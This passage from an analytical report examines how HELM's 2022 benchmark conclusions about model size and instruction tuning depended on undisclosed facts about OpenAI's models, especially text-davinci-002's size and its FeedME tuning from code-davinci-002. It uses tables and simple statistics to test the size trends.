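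Traffic also made response times less reliable. When Narayanan and colleagues sent more queries at once to Anthropic's model, responses took up to twice as long. J1-Grande was often slower than J1-Jumbo, which is ten times its size, because its response times varied much more from one attempt to the next. Both models ran on AI21's own API, so comparing models from the same company does not solve the problem. If someone had timed davinci and text-davinci-002 and found the same speed, that would have indicated equal size only if OpenAI served both models in the same way, which customers could not check.

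Narayanan and colleagues could not have built a reference copy of text-davinci-002, because that requires the model's number of layers and its width. They left out models whose developers had not published these figures. Their copy of davinci used the shape of the 175B model in the GPT-3 paper, so they assumed davinci's size rather than testing it.

Their study also weakens the case for inferring a model's size from its price. They estimated the cost of answering the same queries on rented A100 chips and found it was as little as a tenth of what the companies charged. Those estimates leave out the cost of training, which companies presumably recover through their prices. With a margin that large, a company can set a price that has little to do with the model's size.

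### How far the estimates can be trusted

The evidence for the sizes of the base models is strong, because test scores and embedding widths have different weaknesses but point to the same four models in the GPT-3 paper. Gao tested the completion models themselves, but scores cannot always distinguish neighbouring sizes. Embedding widths can, although they come from related products. Both methods would be wrong about curie only if OpenAI sold a completion model that happened to score like the 6.7B model and built the curie embedding model from a different model. That is possible, but nothing in the evidence suggests it.

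Outsiders estimated the sizes of the text- models mainly from their names. In another thread on OpenAI's forum, *What is the model size of text-davinci-001/002/003?*, a user inferred that all three models had 175B parameters because the original davinci did, and asked whether this was right. The starred sizes in the first version of HELM follow the same pattern. Neither the equal prices nor any published timing made the inference much more reliable, and Gao's method could not be applied to tuned models.

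The API name is a better guide to size for some of these models than for others. The context windows of text-ada-001, text-babbage-001 and text-curie-001 are the same as those of the base models, and Microsoft later gave October 2019 as the end of the training data for both groups. Those details are consistent with OpenAI having tuned the base models, which would have left their sizes unchanged. For text-davinci-002, Microsoft gives a later date, June 2021, and lists the model under GPT-3.5 instead of GPT-3. Tuning on newer text could explain the later date, but OpenAI might also have pretrained a new model, with any number of parameters, and sold it under the old tier name. The size estimate was therefore least certain for text-davinci-002, which ranked first in HELM for accuracy.

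## What was unknown about the tuning of text-davinci-002

In their first headline finding from HELM, Liang and colleagues took two results as a sign that instruction tuning brings broad advantages. Text-davinci-002 was the most accurate model, and Anthropic's 52B model was in the top three despite its modest size. Both companies had tuned their models to follow instructions. Checking this explanation requires knowing how OpenAI tuned text-davinci-002 and which base model it started from. In 2022, many outsiders took both answers from OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, which described a different model.

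### The recipe in the InstructGPT paper

In March 2022, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, explained how they had turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT. They made it in three sizes, 1.3B, 6B and 175B, all with GPT-3's architecture. Most of the training prompts came from users of OpenAI's API, and about 40 contractors supplied the human judgements. The process had three steps:

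1. Contractors wrote good responses to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This is supervised fine-tuning, and its dataset had about 13,000 prompts.
2. Contractors ranked between four and nine model responses to the same prompt, for about 33,000 prompts. The researchers used the rankings to train a 6B reward model, which gives any response a score.
3. The fine-tuned model wrote responses to about 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusted the model's weights to raise the scores.

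The reward model learns from pairs of responses. If it gives the preferred response the score r_w and the other one r_l, its loss for that pair is

−log σ(r_w − r_l), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

σ(r_w − r_l) is the reward model's estimate of the probability that a contractor would prefer the response scored r_w to the one scored r_l. If r_w is two points higher, the estimate is 88%. A contractor can produce 36 such pairs by ranking just nine responses.

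In the third step, a penalty kept the model's word probabilities close to those of the fine-tuned model, because a model can otherwise learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Reinforcement learning also lowered scores on some public benchmarks. Ouyang and colleagues greatly reduced that drop by mixing some of GPT-3's original pretraining text into the training, and they call the models trained with this mixture InstructGPT.

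Ouyang and colleagues measured success mainly by asking contractors which outputs they preferred. The contractors preferred even the 1.3B InstructGPT model's outputs to those of the 175B GPT-3. They preferred the 175B InstructGPT model's outputs to GPT-3's 85% of the time, but this fell to 71% when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. The worked examples in HELM's prompts therefore gave its base models some of the benefit of tuning.

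The InstructGPT paper reports "minimal performance regressions" on public benchmarks, so a reader who believed that text-davinci-002 was the 175B InstructGPT model should have expected it to be about as accurate as davinci on many tests. Instead, it beat davinci in all nine of HELM's question-answering scenarios.

### Why outsiders applied the recipe to text-davinci-002

OpenAI announced the InstructGPT models in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (27 January 2022), before the paper came out. It described reinforcement learning from human feedback as its core technique for training them and made them the default models on its API. OpenAI disclosed only in a footnote that the models on sale were updated versions, trained with the same human feedback data but a "similar but slightly different training method", which it promised to describe in a later publication.

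The press repeated the main message. Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) reported the same day that the model trained on human ratings was now the default for OpenAI's API. In February, InfoQ's *OpenAI Introduces InstructGPT Language Model to Follow Human Instructions* (2022) reported to software developers that OpenAI had fine-tuned GPT-3 with reinforcement learning from human feedback and made the result its new default.

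Specialists also assumed that OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, a 2022 post on the discussion forum LessWrong, corrects an earlier post that had attributed the model's tendency to give a narrow range of answers to RLHF. The writer had discussed this behaviour with dozens of people over several months, and nobody had pointed out that OpenAI had not used RLHF on the model. The writer made the correction after receiving information from what they called "multiple credible sources".

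Forum users were still arguing in 2025 about whether OpenAI had deceived its readers. In the discussion *OpenAI lied about SFT vs. RLHF* (SFT is supervised fine-tuning), one participant called it "pretty definitive" lying. Another thought that OpenAI had never explicitly equated text-davinci-002 with the paper's InstructGPT model but had done little to clear up the confusion. The footnote supports the second participant, since it disclosed a difference in method. But OpenAI used the name InstructGPT for two sets of models with different training and described only one of them in the main text, so the confusion was easy to foresee.

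### What OpenAI's model index disclosed

OpenAI gave a fuller account in its "model index for researchers", a page in its API documentation. The company later took the page down, though an archived copy survives. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models*, relied on it to trace how OpenAI's models descended from one another:

| Model | Series | Starting point | Tuning |
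|---|---|---|---|
| davinci | GPT-3 | None | None |
| text-davinci-001 | GPT-3 | davinci | FeedME |
| code-davinci-002 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3, by a route OpenAI did not specify | None of the instruction-following kind |
| text-davinci-002 | GPT-3.5 | code-davinci-002 | FeedME |
| text-davinci-003 | GPT-3.5 | text-davinci-002 | Reinforcement learning with PPO |

FeedME, short for "Feedback Made Easy", is supervised fine-tuning in which the model learns to imitate responses written by people and model outputs that human raters scored 7 out of 7 for overall quality. Outputs with lower ratings are left out, and unlike in RLHF, no reward model scores the model's own attempts during training. The contractors in the InstructGPT study also rated outputs on a scale from 1 to 7, which fits OpenAI's statement that it had used the same feedback data for the API models.

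FeedME may still have passed on some effects of reinforcement learning. According to a comment under the LessWrong post, Jan Leike, who had co-written OpenAI's January announcement, said the top-rated outputs came from "a mix of previously trained models", with very few samples from base models, if any. He did not specify how OpenAI had trained those models. If some had been trained with RLHF, text-davinci-002 would have learned to imitate their style without any reinforcement learning of its own.

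The index listed code-davinci-002, which had been trained on ordinary text and billions of lines of source code, as the base of text-davinci-002. This was the bigger surprise, because OpenAI does not seem to have used the name GPT-3.5 publicly before the index, and outsiders had no reason to think that text-davinci-002 was anything other than a GPT-3 model.

The 4,000-token context window that HELM's table lists for text-davinci-002 had been a clue to its base model. Among OpenAI's other models, only code-davinci-002 had a window that long, and text-davinci-002 most likely inherited it. HELM's text- family therefore mixed two generations. The three smaller models appeared to be tuned versions of GPT-3, while text-davinci-002 was a tuned version of GPT-3.5.

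The index did not give the size of text-davinci-002. OpenAI had also not explained how the training of the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 series differed, so Ye and colleagues drew only a dashed arrow from GPT-3 to GPT-3.5 in their diagram. OpenAI warned that it might have used different data for models tuned by the same method. A comment on LessWrong noted that the index had no information yet on ada or text-ada-001.

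Accounts of when the index appeared differ slightly. A participant in the 2025 discussion dates it to October 2022. But in the LessWrong post, the writer knew of nothing from OpenAI on the difference in method except the January footnote, and a reader then replied that OpenAI had "just released" a description of its models. Another copy of *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* shows that the post had been cited by 23 November 2022. Perhaps few people noticed the index at first. It became known too late to shape the first version of HELM, which appeared on 16 November.

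In the revised version, Liang and colleagues still describe the text- models as GPT-3 models fine-tuned with human feedback, even though they cite the index. They make the same assumption in their contamination warnings for text-davinci-002, which rely on the overlap OpenAI measured between the tests and GPT-3's training data. If text-davinci-002 descended from code-davinci-002, that measurement covers at most part of its training data, and the newer data could have contained more of the test questions.

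### Other possible causes of the lead

If text-davinci-002 had been davinci plus instruction tuning, the difference between their scores would have measured the effect of the tuning. But the two models differed in at least four ways:

| | davinci | text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|
| End of training data, according to Microsoft | October 2019 | June 2021 |
| Pretraining material | Internet text | Text and billions of lines of source code |
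| Context window | 2,048 tokens | 4,000 tokens |
| Tuning | None | FeedME |

Any of these could have raised its scores. OpenAI may also have trained the newer base model on more text, or trained it better. OpenAI's description of tuning suggests that the base model matters a great deal. In its January announcement, OpenAI wrote that the InstructGPT process used less than 2% of the computing power and data of pretraining, which limited how much the model could learn from it. OpenAI suggested thinking of the process as one that "unlocks" capabilities GPT-3 already had. If so, tuning can bring out knowledge and skill that are hard to elicit from a base model, but a large gain in knowledge would have to come mostly from pretraining. FeedME was a different method, and OpenAI gave no comparable figure for it.

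Tuning could also help in a narrower way, by training a model on the kind of task in the test. The prompts in the InstructGPT data included question answering and summarisation, both core tasks in HELM. Ye and colleagues saw a possible sign of this effect in text-davinci-001, which did about as well as its successors on reading comprehension but badly at labelling names and parts of speech. They suggest that the difference may depend on which tasks OpenAI included in the fine-tuning, but they could not identify those tasks from OpenAI's documentation. If text-davinci-002 had been trained to answer questions about passages, its lead in HELM's question-answering scenarios would be weaker evidence for the benefit of instruction tuning in general.

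Anthropic tuned its 52B model, Liang and colleagues' other example, with reinforcement learning from human feedback, so the two models that HELM groups as instruction-tuned were tuned in different ways. Cohere's similarly sized model was in the top five for accuracy without any disclosed instruction tuning, though Cohere may have done some privately. T0++, which BigScience had also tuned, was not among the ten most accurate models, but this is weak evidence against tuning because the model is small and HELM's prompts did not suit it.

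HELM did not include text-davinci-001, the model that would have helped most in separating the effect of tuning from that of the newer base model. OpenAI had made text-davinci-001 from davinci with FeedME, so comparing it with davinci would have come close to isolating the effect of tuning. Comparing it with text-davinci-002 would have given an idea of how much the newer base contributed, although OpenAI may have changed the tuning data as well.

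### Comparing the model with its own base

HELM included both text-davinci-002 and code-davinci-002, the model OpenAI had tuned to make it. HELM tested code-davinci-002 only on reasoning tasks, with 57,051 queries compared with 599,815 for text-davinci-002. These tasks included GSM8K, a set of primary-school math word problems, and artificial reasoning problems written in ordinary English.

| Model | GSM8K | Synthetic reasoning in English |
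|---|---|---|
| code-davinci-002 | 52.1% | 72.7% |
| text-davinci-002 | 35.0% | 65.1% |
| Next-best text model | 16% at most | 29.4% (OPT 175B) |

The base model, code-davinci-002, scored 17.1 percentage points higher than its tuned version, text-davinci-002, on GSM8K and 7.6 points higher on the synthetic problems. Both scored far higher than the other text models. Since code-davinci-002 did so without instruction tuning, the most likely explanation for text-davinci-002's strong reasoning scores is that it got most of its ability from the base model and lost some of it in tuning. Anthropic's model scored no more than 16% on GSM8K despite extensive tuning on human preferences.

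These results don't show which part of the newer pretraining helped. Source code is an obvious candidate, and Liang and colleagues observe that the code models consistently did better than the text models on reasoning. But code-cushman-001 had also trained on code, and it too scored no more than 16% on GSM8K. It was older and probably much smaller, so code may help only when combined with size or other improvements.

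Reasoning is also where a model trained on code might be expected to do especially well. HELM's core scenarios mostly test other things, such as finding an answer in a passage or recalling a fact. Evidence on how code-davinci-002 does on those tasks has to come from outside HELM.

Ye and colleagues compared six OpenAI models on 21 datasets covering nine kinds of language task. They tested each model with and without worked examples in the prompt, and for most of the models they used three different prompts per dataset. On one dataset of laptop reviews, the models had to judge whether the writer was positive or negative about a particular feature. The accuracies on the 331 unaltered test items of one of its subsets were as follows:

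| Model | No examples | One example | Three examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-001 | 85.3% | 82.9% | 83.4% |
| text-davinci-002 | 86.4% | 86.1% | 85.5% |
| code-davinci-002 | 93.2% | 96.3% | 97.0% |

The two models tuned with FeedME scored within about three points of each other despite having different bases. The untuned code-davinci-002 scored well above both, and its lead over text-davinci-002 grew from 6.8 points without examples to 11.5 points with three. Worked examples helped the base model but had no effect on the tuned one, so HELM's format might have suited code-davinci-002 well.

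The exact figures call for some caution because Ye and colleagues tested code-davinci-002 on only 100 items per dataset, against as many as 1,000 for text-davinci-002. With 100 items and an accuracy of 97%, chance could shift the score by about three points in either direction. That is too little to explain a gap of 11.5 points, but it matters for smaller differences. On a similar dataset of restaurant reviews, code-davinci-002 scored 94.3% without examples and text-davinci-002 scored 91.5%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

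Among the other tasks, text-davinci-002 did better than its base at deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing and at working out what a pronoun refers to, but it was about equal or worse on the rest, especially when the prompt contained examples. Ye and colleagues link this to what OpenAI calls the "alignment tax", the loss of accuracy on some tasks that can come with training a model to do what people want. When they gave no examples, code-davinci-002 was the best of the models at reading comprehension, the task closest to several of HELM's question-answering scenarios. If it had also been the best with HELM's prompts, text-davinci-002 would have scored below the model it was made from in some of those scenarios.

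OpenAI used reinforcement learning to make text-davinci-003, the next model in the series. Ye and colleagues found it about as accurate as text-davinci-002 on most tasks and worse on two. This comparison gives only a rough idea of what reinforcement learning added, since OpenAI may also have changed the data. But it suggests that the widespread mistake about RLHF mattered less for explaining HELM's accuracy scores than the mistake about the base model did.

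Tuning may still have been useful. Ye and colleagues found that davinci often gave no usable answer when a prompt had no examples and did not end with a word such as "Answer". A model that follows plain requests is much more convenient for customers, and it can also score higher on tests without examples because it answers in the right form. HELM's worked examples reduce that advantage, which makes it harder to attribute all of text-davinci-002's lead to tuning. It would be clearer how much of the lead came from tuning if someone had run davinci, text-davinci-001, code-davinci-002 and text-davinci-002 on HELM's core scenarios with the same prompts. OpenAI scheduled davinci and the two text- models for withdrawal from its API on 4 January 2024, and outsiders had no other way to run them.

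## How the missing facts affected HELM's size trends

In the summary of their findings, Liang and colleagues made three claims about model size and accuracy:

- Within a model family, larger models are reliably more accurate.
- Across families, size is not a good predictor of accuracy on any scenario.
- Every model that won more than 55% of its head-to-head comparisons on accuracy has at least 50B parameters. Ten models passed that mark.

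Liang and colleagues kept all three claims when they changed the sizes of OpenAI's text- models from figures such as "175B*" to "Unknown". The claims depend on those sizes to different degrees. Readers can check how much by using a chart in the first version of the paper, which ranks 28 models by win rate for accuracy. In the table below, an asterisk marks a size that the researchers assumed.

| Rank | Model | Size | Rank | Model | Size |
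|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | text-davinci-002 | 175B* | 15 | text-curie-001 | 6.7B* |
| 2 | TNLG v2 | 530B | 16 | TNLG v2 | 6.7B |
| 3 | Anthropic's model | 52B | 17 | curie | 6.7B |
| 4 | OPT | 175B | 18 | GPT-J | 6B |
| 5 | Cohere xlarge | 52.4B | 19 | Cohere medium | 6.1B |
| 6 | J1-Jumbo | 178B | 20 | text-babbage-001 | 1.3B* |
| 7 | davinci | 175B | 21 | UL2 | 20B |
| 8 | GLM | 130B | 22 | T0++ | 11B |
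| 9 | OPT | 66B | 23 | T5 | 11B |
| 10 | BLOOM | 176B | 24 | YaLM | 100B |
| 11 | J1-Grande | 17B | 25 | babbage | 1.3B |
| 12 | Cohere large | 13.1B | 26 | ada | 350M |
| 13 | GPT-NeoX | 20B | 27 | text-ada-001 | 350M* |
| 14 | J1-Large | 7.5B | 28 | Cohere small | 410M |

### Size within a family

Six families have more than one model in the table, and in all six, every larger model ranks above every smaller one. This claim depends only on the order of the sizes, so it can hold even where the exact figures are wrong.

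The size order of the text- series is inferred from OpenAI's tier names and prices. The series would still be in order if text-davinci-002 had only 13B parameters, as long as text-curie-001 had 6.7B. Leaving out the series also changes little, because the other five families remain. If size had no effect and every order within a family were equally likely, all five would come out in order of size about once in 14,000 tries. However, Cohere and AI21 may have changed their training between models. The three families with the best evidence of uniform training (OPT, TNLG v2 and the GPT-3 base models) still provide fairly good evidence that size helps, since all three would come out in order by chance about once in 96 tries.

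It is harder to tell how much of the text- series' trend comes from size. Text-davinci-002 ranks 14 places above text-curie-001, while davinci ranks 10 places above curie. If the tier names are a good guide to size, the size ratio is the same in both pairs. But text-davinci-002 also seems to come from a newer base model, so the larger gap in the text- series does not measure the effect of size alone.

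The claim also holds better for win rates than for single scenarios. Liang and colleagues write that accuracy "consistently improves" as the models in a family get larger, but their results include exceptions. On IMDB, where a model judges whether a film review is positive or negative, ada scored 78.4% and the larger babbage about 52%, barely better than guessing. J1-Jumbo scored a few points below both smaller J1 models on the same test. On RAFT, a set of 11 text-classification tasks, J1-Grande scored 80.0% and J1-Jumbo slightly less. A win rate combines 16 scenarios, so a few such reversals do not change the order.

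### The "much smaller" variants

Liang and colleagues base their case for instruction tuning on text-davinci-002 and Anthropic's model. They set aside the other three text- models, which rank 15th, 20th and 27th, as "much smaller" variants. Their case therefore depends on an assumption about size. If those three models are not much smaller, then three of the five tuned models did badly for some other reason, and the low ranks could be evidence against instruction tuning.

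The tier names also allow a more useful comparison. If OpenAI made the three variants by tuning its base models, each variant has the same size as the base model in its tier, whatever that size is. The ranks then compare as follows:

| Tier | Rank of base model | Rank of text- model | Places gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 26 | 27 | −1 |
| babbage | 25 | 20 | 5 |
| curie | 17 | 15 | 2 |
| davinci | 7 | 1 | 6 |

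In the three lower tiers, where tuning is the only known difference, the tuned model ranked an average of two places higher than the untuned one. Rank is a crude measure because the accuracy gap between adjacent models varies, and tuning may help larger models more. Still, these tiers provide little support for the broad advantages Liang and colleagues attribute to instruction tuning, at least when the prompt contains worked examples.

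The revised paper relies on an assumed size in two other places. The first is in information retrieval, where a model ranks passages by how well they answer a search query. Liang and colleagues suggest that the language models may be slow at this task because of their size, and note that the two most accurate ones have more than 100B parameters. That is true of TNLG v2, but the other is text-davinci-002, whose size was undisclosed. In their findings on disinformation, they also include text-davinci-002 and Anthropic's model among "the largest models", although Anthropic's is the smallest of the ten models with a listed size above 50B.

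### The 50B threshold

The claim about the threshold covers ten models, and all but text-davinci-002 have a listed size. The claim is therefore unproven as stated. Text-davinci-002 is the most accurate model in the study, and it would be a counterexample if it had 13B parameters.

The pattern behind the claim holds without that model. HELM has ten models with listed sizes above 50B parameters, and nine of them rank highest for accuracy among the models of known size. The tenth, YaLM, won less than 25% of its comparisons. Liang and colleagues suggest that its Russian training text may be the reason.

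A careful version of the claim would cover only models of known size. Removing text-davinci-002 from the pool slightly complicates even this version, because it raises the other models' win rates. A model that had won 53% of its 432 comparisons and lost all 16 against text-davinci-002 would win 55% of the remaining 416. J1-Grande, which has 17B parameters and ranks 11th, would be an exception to the claim if its original win rate had been between 53% and 55%.

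The 50B figure is also imprecise, because HELM includes no model with a listed size between 20B and 52B. Its results would fit a threshold of 25B just as well. They would also fit a steady improvement with no threshold, since a gap in the sizes tested can look like a jump in ability.

Some of the models below the gap had other disadvantages. T5 and UL2 had context windows of only 512 tokens and T0++ had one of 1,024, while the other text models had about 2,000 or more. Fewer worked examples fit into the shorter windows. These three models have 11B to 20B parameters but rank below the 6B-parameter GPT-J. Google had not designed T5 to learn from examples in a prompt or to follow instructions. Liang and colleagues expect that their prompts suited small models poorly in general, and warn against concluding that these models are inaccurate under all conditions.

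### The chart of accuracy against size

In the first version of the paper, Liang and colleagues plotted accuracy against parameter count in two charts. The upper chart shows the models' accuracy on each scenario. The lower chart shows the best accuracy achieved by any model up to each size. The researchers put models of similar size into ten groups and labelled each group with its models' names.

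Text-davinci-002 is grouped with six models that have between 100B and 178B parameters. Each of the three smaller text- models is in the same group as the base model of its tier. The chart labels use short names for OpenAI's models, without sizes or asterisks, so a reader looking only at the charts can't tell that four of the positions are assumptions.

The revised paper has only the cumulative chart. Neither its caption nor the accompanying text explains how Liang and colleagues treated text-davinci-002 after they changed its size to "Unknown". The choice matters because this model has the best score in all nine question-answering scenarios. MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions from many subjects, shows how much. Text-davinci-002 scored 57.0% on it, and the next-best model, Anthropic's, scored 49.8%. The cumulative curve would have the following values:

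| Position of text-davinci-002 | Best score up to 53B | Best score up to 530B |
|---|---|---|
| At 175B | 49.8% | 57.0% |
| Left out | 49.8% | 49.8% |
| At 13B | 57.0% | 57.0% |

HELM's accuracy trend above 53B parameters depends on the size assumed for one model, text-davinci-002. If it is assumed to have 175B parameters, accuracy seems to keep rising. If it is left out or assumed to have 13B, a tenfold increase in parameters brings no improvement.

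The missing facts hardly affect the size trends on other scenarios. On HellaSwag, for example, text-davinci-002 scored 81.5% and Cohere's 52.4B model scored 81.1%, so the curve is almost flat above 53B.

Liang and colleagues saw notable jumps in the best accuracy near 12B and 50B parameters on many scenarios and traced them to T0++ and Anthropic's model. BigScience had trained T0++ specifically to respond well to prompts, and Anthropic had used RLHF, so Liang and colleagues concluded that changes in training probably confound the effect of size. The same reasoning applies to any jump that text-davinci-002 causes at 175B, where both the model's size and its training are uncertain.

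HELM called the overall relation between size and accuracy "very chaotic" when model families were ignored. The disorder comes partly from the tests. In one scenario, davinci read a passage and answered a question about it, scoring 0.376, 0.611 or 0.636 depending on which worked examples the prompt contained. This random variation makes a trend harder to see on a single scenario even when every parameter count is correct.

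#### Predictors other than size

Liang and colleagues expected accuracy to relate more clearly to training compute, the total amount of calculation used to train a model, but they had too little data to test this. Compute depends on both the number of parameters and the number of training tokens, so the analysis would have required even more information from the developers.

HELM also tested a way to predict accuracy without parameter counts. The models' interfaces returned probabilities, so the researchers could measure how well each model predicted text from the Pile, in bits per byte (lower is better). This measure also predicted accuracy poorly across model families. One reason may be that some developers had trained on the Pile and others had not.

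Post-training also seems to distort this measure. In the first version, Liang and colleagues plotted it for 15 API models. Text-curie-001 was worse at predicting the Pile than the base model ada, although it ranks 11 places higher for accuracy. All three smaller text- models did worse than their base models, but text-davinci-002 did better than davinci. If tuning normally makes a model worse at predicting ordinary text, something else must have improved text-davinci-002, which fits the later disclosure that it was built on a newer base model.

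### How missing facts change a slope

A simple statistical model shows how the two kinds of missing information distort a size trend. Suppose that a model's score follows

score = a + b · log N + c · T + error,

where N is the parameter count and T is 1 for a model with post-training and 0 for one without. With logarithms to base 10, b is the number of points gained from a tenfold increase in size. The constant c is the number of points that post-training adds at a given size.

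Someone who plots scores against size alone leaves out T. The slope of the fitted line is the covariance of the scores with log N, divided by the variance of log N. Putting the equation above into that ratio gives, on average,

fitted slope = b + c · Cov(log N, T) / Var(log N).

If the tuned models tend to be larger than the others, the covariance is positive and the line is too steep, because its slope also includes an effect of tuning. If they tend to be smaller, the line is too flat.

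The next table shows the ratio, calculated from the model sizes in HELM, and the resulting error for c = 20 points of win rate, a value invented for illustration. T0++ counts as untuned, as it does in HELM's discussion of instruction tuning.

| Models | Size of text-davinci-002 | Models counted as tuned | Cov / Var | Error in the slope if c = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 28 | 175B | Anthropic's and all four text- models | −0.08 | −1.5 points |
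| All 28 | 175B | Anthropic's and text-davinci-002 | +0.07 | +1.4 points |
| Top ten | 175B | Anthropic's and text-davinci-002 | −0.36 | −7 points |
| Top ten | 13B | Anthropic's and text-davinci-002 | −0.69 | −14 points |

For all 28 models, the error is small, and its direction depends on whether the three smaller text- models count as tuned. The four lowest-ranked models won less than 25% of their comparisons, and the nine highest-ranked models of known size won more than 55%. The geometric mean size of the higher-ranked group is about 260 times that of the lower-ranked group. Win rate therefore rises by at least 12 points for each tenfold increase in size, so an error of 1.5 points would not hide the trend.

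Among the ten most accurate models, the error could be much larger. The two tuned models are smaller on average than the other eight, so leaving out T understates the benefit of extra parameters. If tuning were worth 20 points, a flat line through these ten models would be consistent with a true gain of 7 points for each tenfold increase in size, or 14 points if text-davinci-002 had 13B parameters. The weak relation between size and rank at the top of the table therefore doesn't prove that increasing size had stopped improving accuracy.

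The calculation treats all tuning as equal, although OpenAI and Anthropic used different methods. It also counts Cohere's and AI21's models as untuned only because those companies had disclosed no tuning. If either company had tuned its models without disclosing it, the ratio would change.

Wrong sizes have a different effect. If the recorded values of log N contain random errors that are unrelated to the true values, the fitted slope is on average

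b · Var(true) / (Var(true) + Var(error)).

The fraction is always less than 1, so random errors flatten the line. Suppose a typical error makes a size three times too large or too small. If HELM's sizes are taken as true, such errors in all 28 sizes would reduce the slope by 23%. Errors in only the sizes of the four "text-" models would reduce it by 4%, and an error in the size of text-davinci-002 alone would reduce the slope among the top ten models by 21%.

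These are averages over many possible errors, but each model's size was guessed only once. The guesses were not random either, since they all came from the tier names. If OpenAI had used smaller models than those names suggested, all four errors would have been in the same direction. For text-davinci-002, trying different sizes and seeing how the results change is more informative.

### Trying different sizes for text-davinci-002

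Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely the order of the models by size matches their order by win rate. It is 1 if the orders are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Without ties, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6 · Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models. With text-davinci-002 at 175B, n is 28 and Σd² is 723, which gives 0.80. The following results include the usual correction for models of equal size:

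| Size of text-davinci-002 | All models | Most accurate models only |
|---|---|---|
| 175B | 0.80 | 0.06 |
| Left out | 0.79 | 0.03 |
| 13B | 0.75 | −0.26 |

The right-hand column covers the top ten, or the remaining nine when text-davinci-002 is left out. The middle row assumes the other models would keep their order. They probably would, because text-davinci-002 lost fewer than a tenth of its comparisons and removing it takes few wins from any other model.

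The undisclosed size of text-davinci-002 makes little difference to the study as a whole. If it had more parameters than any other model, the correlation would rise only to 0.81, so every size from 13B upwards gives a value between 0.75 and 0.81. Removing all four text- models gives 0.78. YaLM, whose size Yandex published, has at least as much influence as text-davinci-002, since leaving it out raises the correlation from 0.80 to 0.87.

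The correlation can be as high as 0.80 even though Liang and colleagues called the relation chaotic, because they were describing the separate scenarios, and a win rate smooths out much of the variation between them. The sizes also range from 350M to 530B, a factor of about 1,500, and even a loose relation produces a high rank correlation over such a range. They also wrote that "scale seems to be a key determinant of accuracy" overall, and the result for all models supports this.

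Among the most accurate models, size and accuracy are almost unrelated, and the assumed size can change the sign of the correlation. With only ten models, the correlation would have to be at least about 0.65 in either direction before chance became an unlikely explanation, and none of the three values comes close. A customer choosing among the best models in 2022 could have learned little from their parameter counts, even if OpenAI had published the missing one.

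### What the known sizes already showed

Much of the evidence against size as a predictor of performance doesn't depend on guessing the sizes of the text- models. Four models have between 175B and 178B parameters, and they rank 4th, 6th, 7th and 10th. Cohere's 52.4B model ranks above three of them. On RAFT, the 6B GPT-J scored at least 78%, compared with 67.5% for davinci and 50.8% for Anthropic's model. RAFT is also one of the few cases in which davinci beat text-davinci-002, which scored 66.7%.

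Summarisation is a partial exception. Liang and colleagues found a strong correlation between model size and summarisation scores based on how many two-word sequences a summary shared with a reference summary. On XSUM, a set of news articles with very short summaries, TNLG v2 (530B) scored 17.9 points and OPT (175B) scored 15.6, while no other model scored above 14. This is hard to reconcile with their statement that size is not a good predictor on any scenario. But they also found that such scores largely failed to reflect the differences in quality they could see for themselves, so higher scores may not mean better summaries.

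#### TNLG v2 and Anthropic's 52B model

Liang and colleagues put the most emphasis on comparing TNLG v2 (530B) with Anthropic's model (52B). The two rank second and third, although TNLG v2 is ten times as large. Anthropic's model was the second most accurate in five of the nine question-answering scenarios, and TNLG v2 was third in six. On HellaSwag the two scored 80.4% and 79.9%. Liang and colleagues concluded that adding parameters may be a less efficient way to improve accuracy than other means, such as training on human feedback.

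The comparison shows that a 52B model could compete with a 530B one, but it is weaker evidence that human feedback was the reason. Anthropic's model also had a context window of 8,192 tokens, four times that of TNLG v2, so it could take longer prompts. Cohere's model of almost the same size came fifth without any disclosed tuning, which suggests that good data or longer training may be enough to bring a model of about 50B parameters close to the top.

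The format of the questions may have helped Anthropic's model too. Liang and colleagues compared ways of presenting multiple-choice questions on six models, though TNLG v2 was not one of them. On OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, the results for two of the six were:

| Format | Anthropic's model (52B) | OPT (175B) |
|---|---|---|
| All answers in one prompt, as in an exam | 69.6% | 30.9% |
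| Each answer in a separate prompt | 44.4% | 44.6% |
| Separate prompts, adjusted for how likely each answer is by itself | 55.8% | 58.6% |

On three multiple-choice scenarios, the exam format was the best one for Anthropic's model and the worst for the other five. Anthropic's model was far ahead in that format and slightly behind in the other two. HELM used the exam format for MMLU, where Anthropic's model came second overall. If each model had used its own best format on OpenBookQA, the lead of Anthropic's model over OPT would have been 11 points instead of 39. Some of the apparent advantage of tuning over size may therefore be specific to one prompt format.

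TNLG v2 was better than Anthropic's model at recalling facts. It led by almost ten points on questions without a source passage, and it scored 34.3% to Anthropic's 22.3% on WikiFact, which tests whether a model can complete factual statements. Liang and colleagues took this as support for the hypothesis that size is especially useful for storing facts. But Cohere's 52.4B model scored 33.4% on WikiFact, less than a point below TNLG v2, with about a tenth of the parameters. Something other than size must therefore explain much of the WikiFact gap between TNLG v2 and Anthropic's model. Differences in training data could explain it, or Anthropic's tuning may have made its model worse at recalling facts.

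## Truthfulness and bias results read against model size

Researchers expected larger models to do better on HELM's accuracy tests, but some expected them to do worse on truthfulness and social bias. A larger model imitates its training text more closely, so it may also imitate more of the falsehoods and prejudices in that text. If so, building larger models would make the problem worse, and developers would need another way to pursue AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend.

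### TruthfulQA's size trend

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tested language models on 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. A good text predictor is likely to repeat a false answer that is common in its training text. Lin and colleagues call such an answer an imitative falsehood, and they expected these to become more frequent with model size, a pattern they named "inverse scaling". Errors like GPT-3's answer of 14,812 for 1,241 × 123, which is 152,643, should become less frequent, because a larger model learns its training data better.

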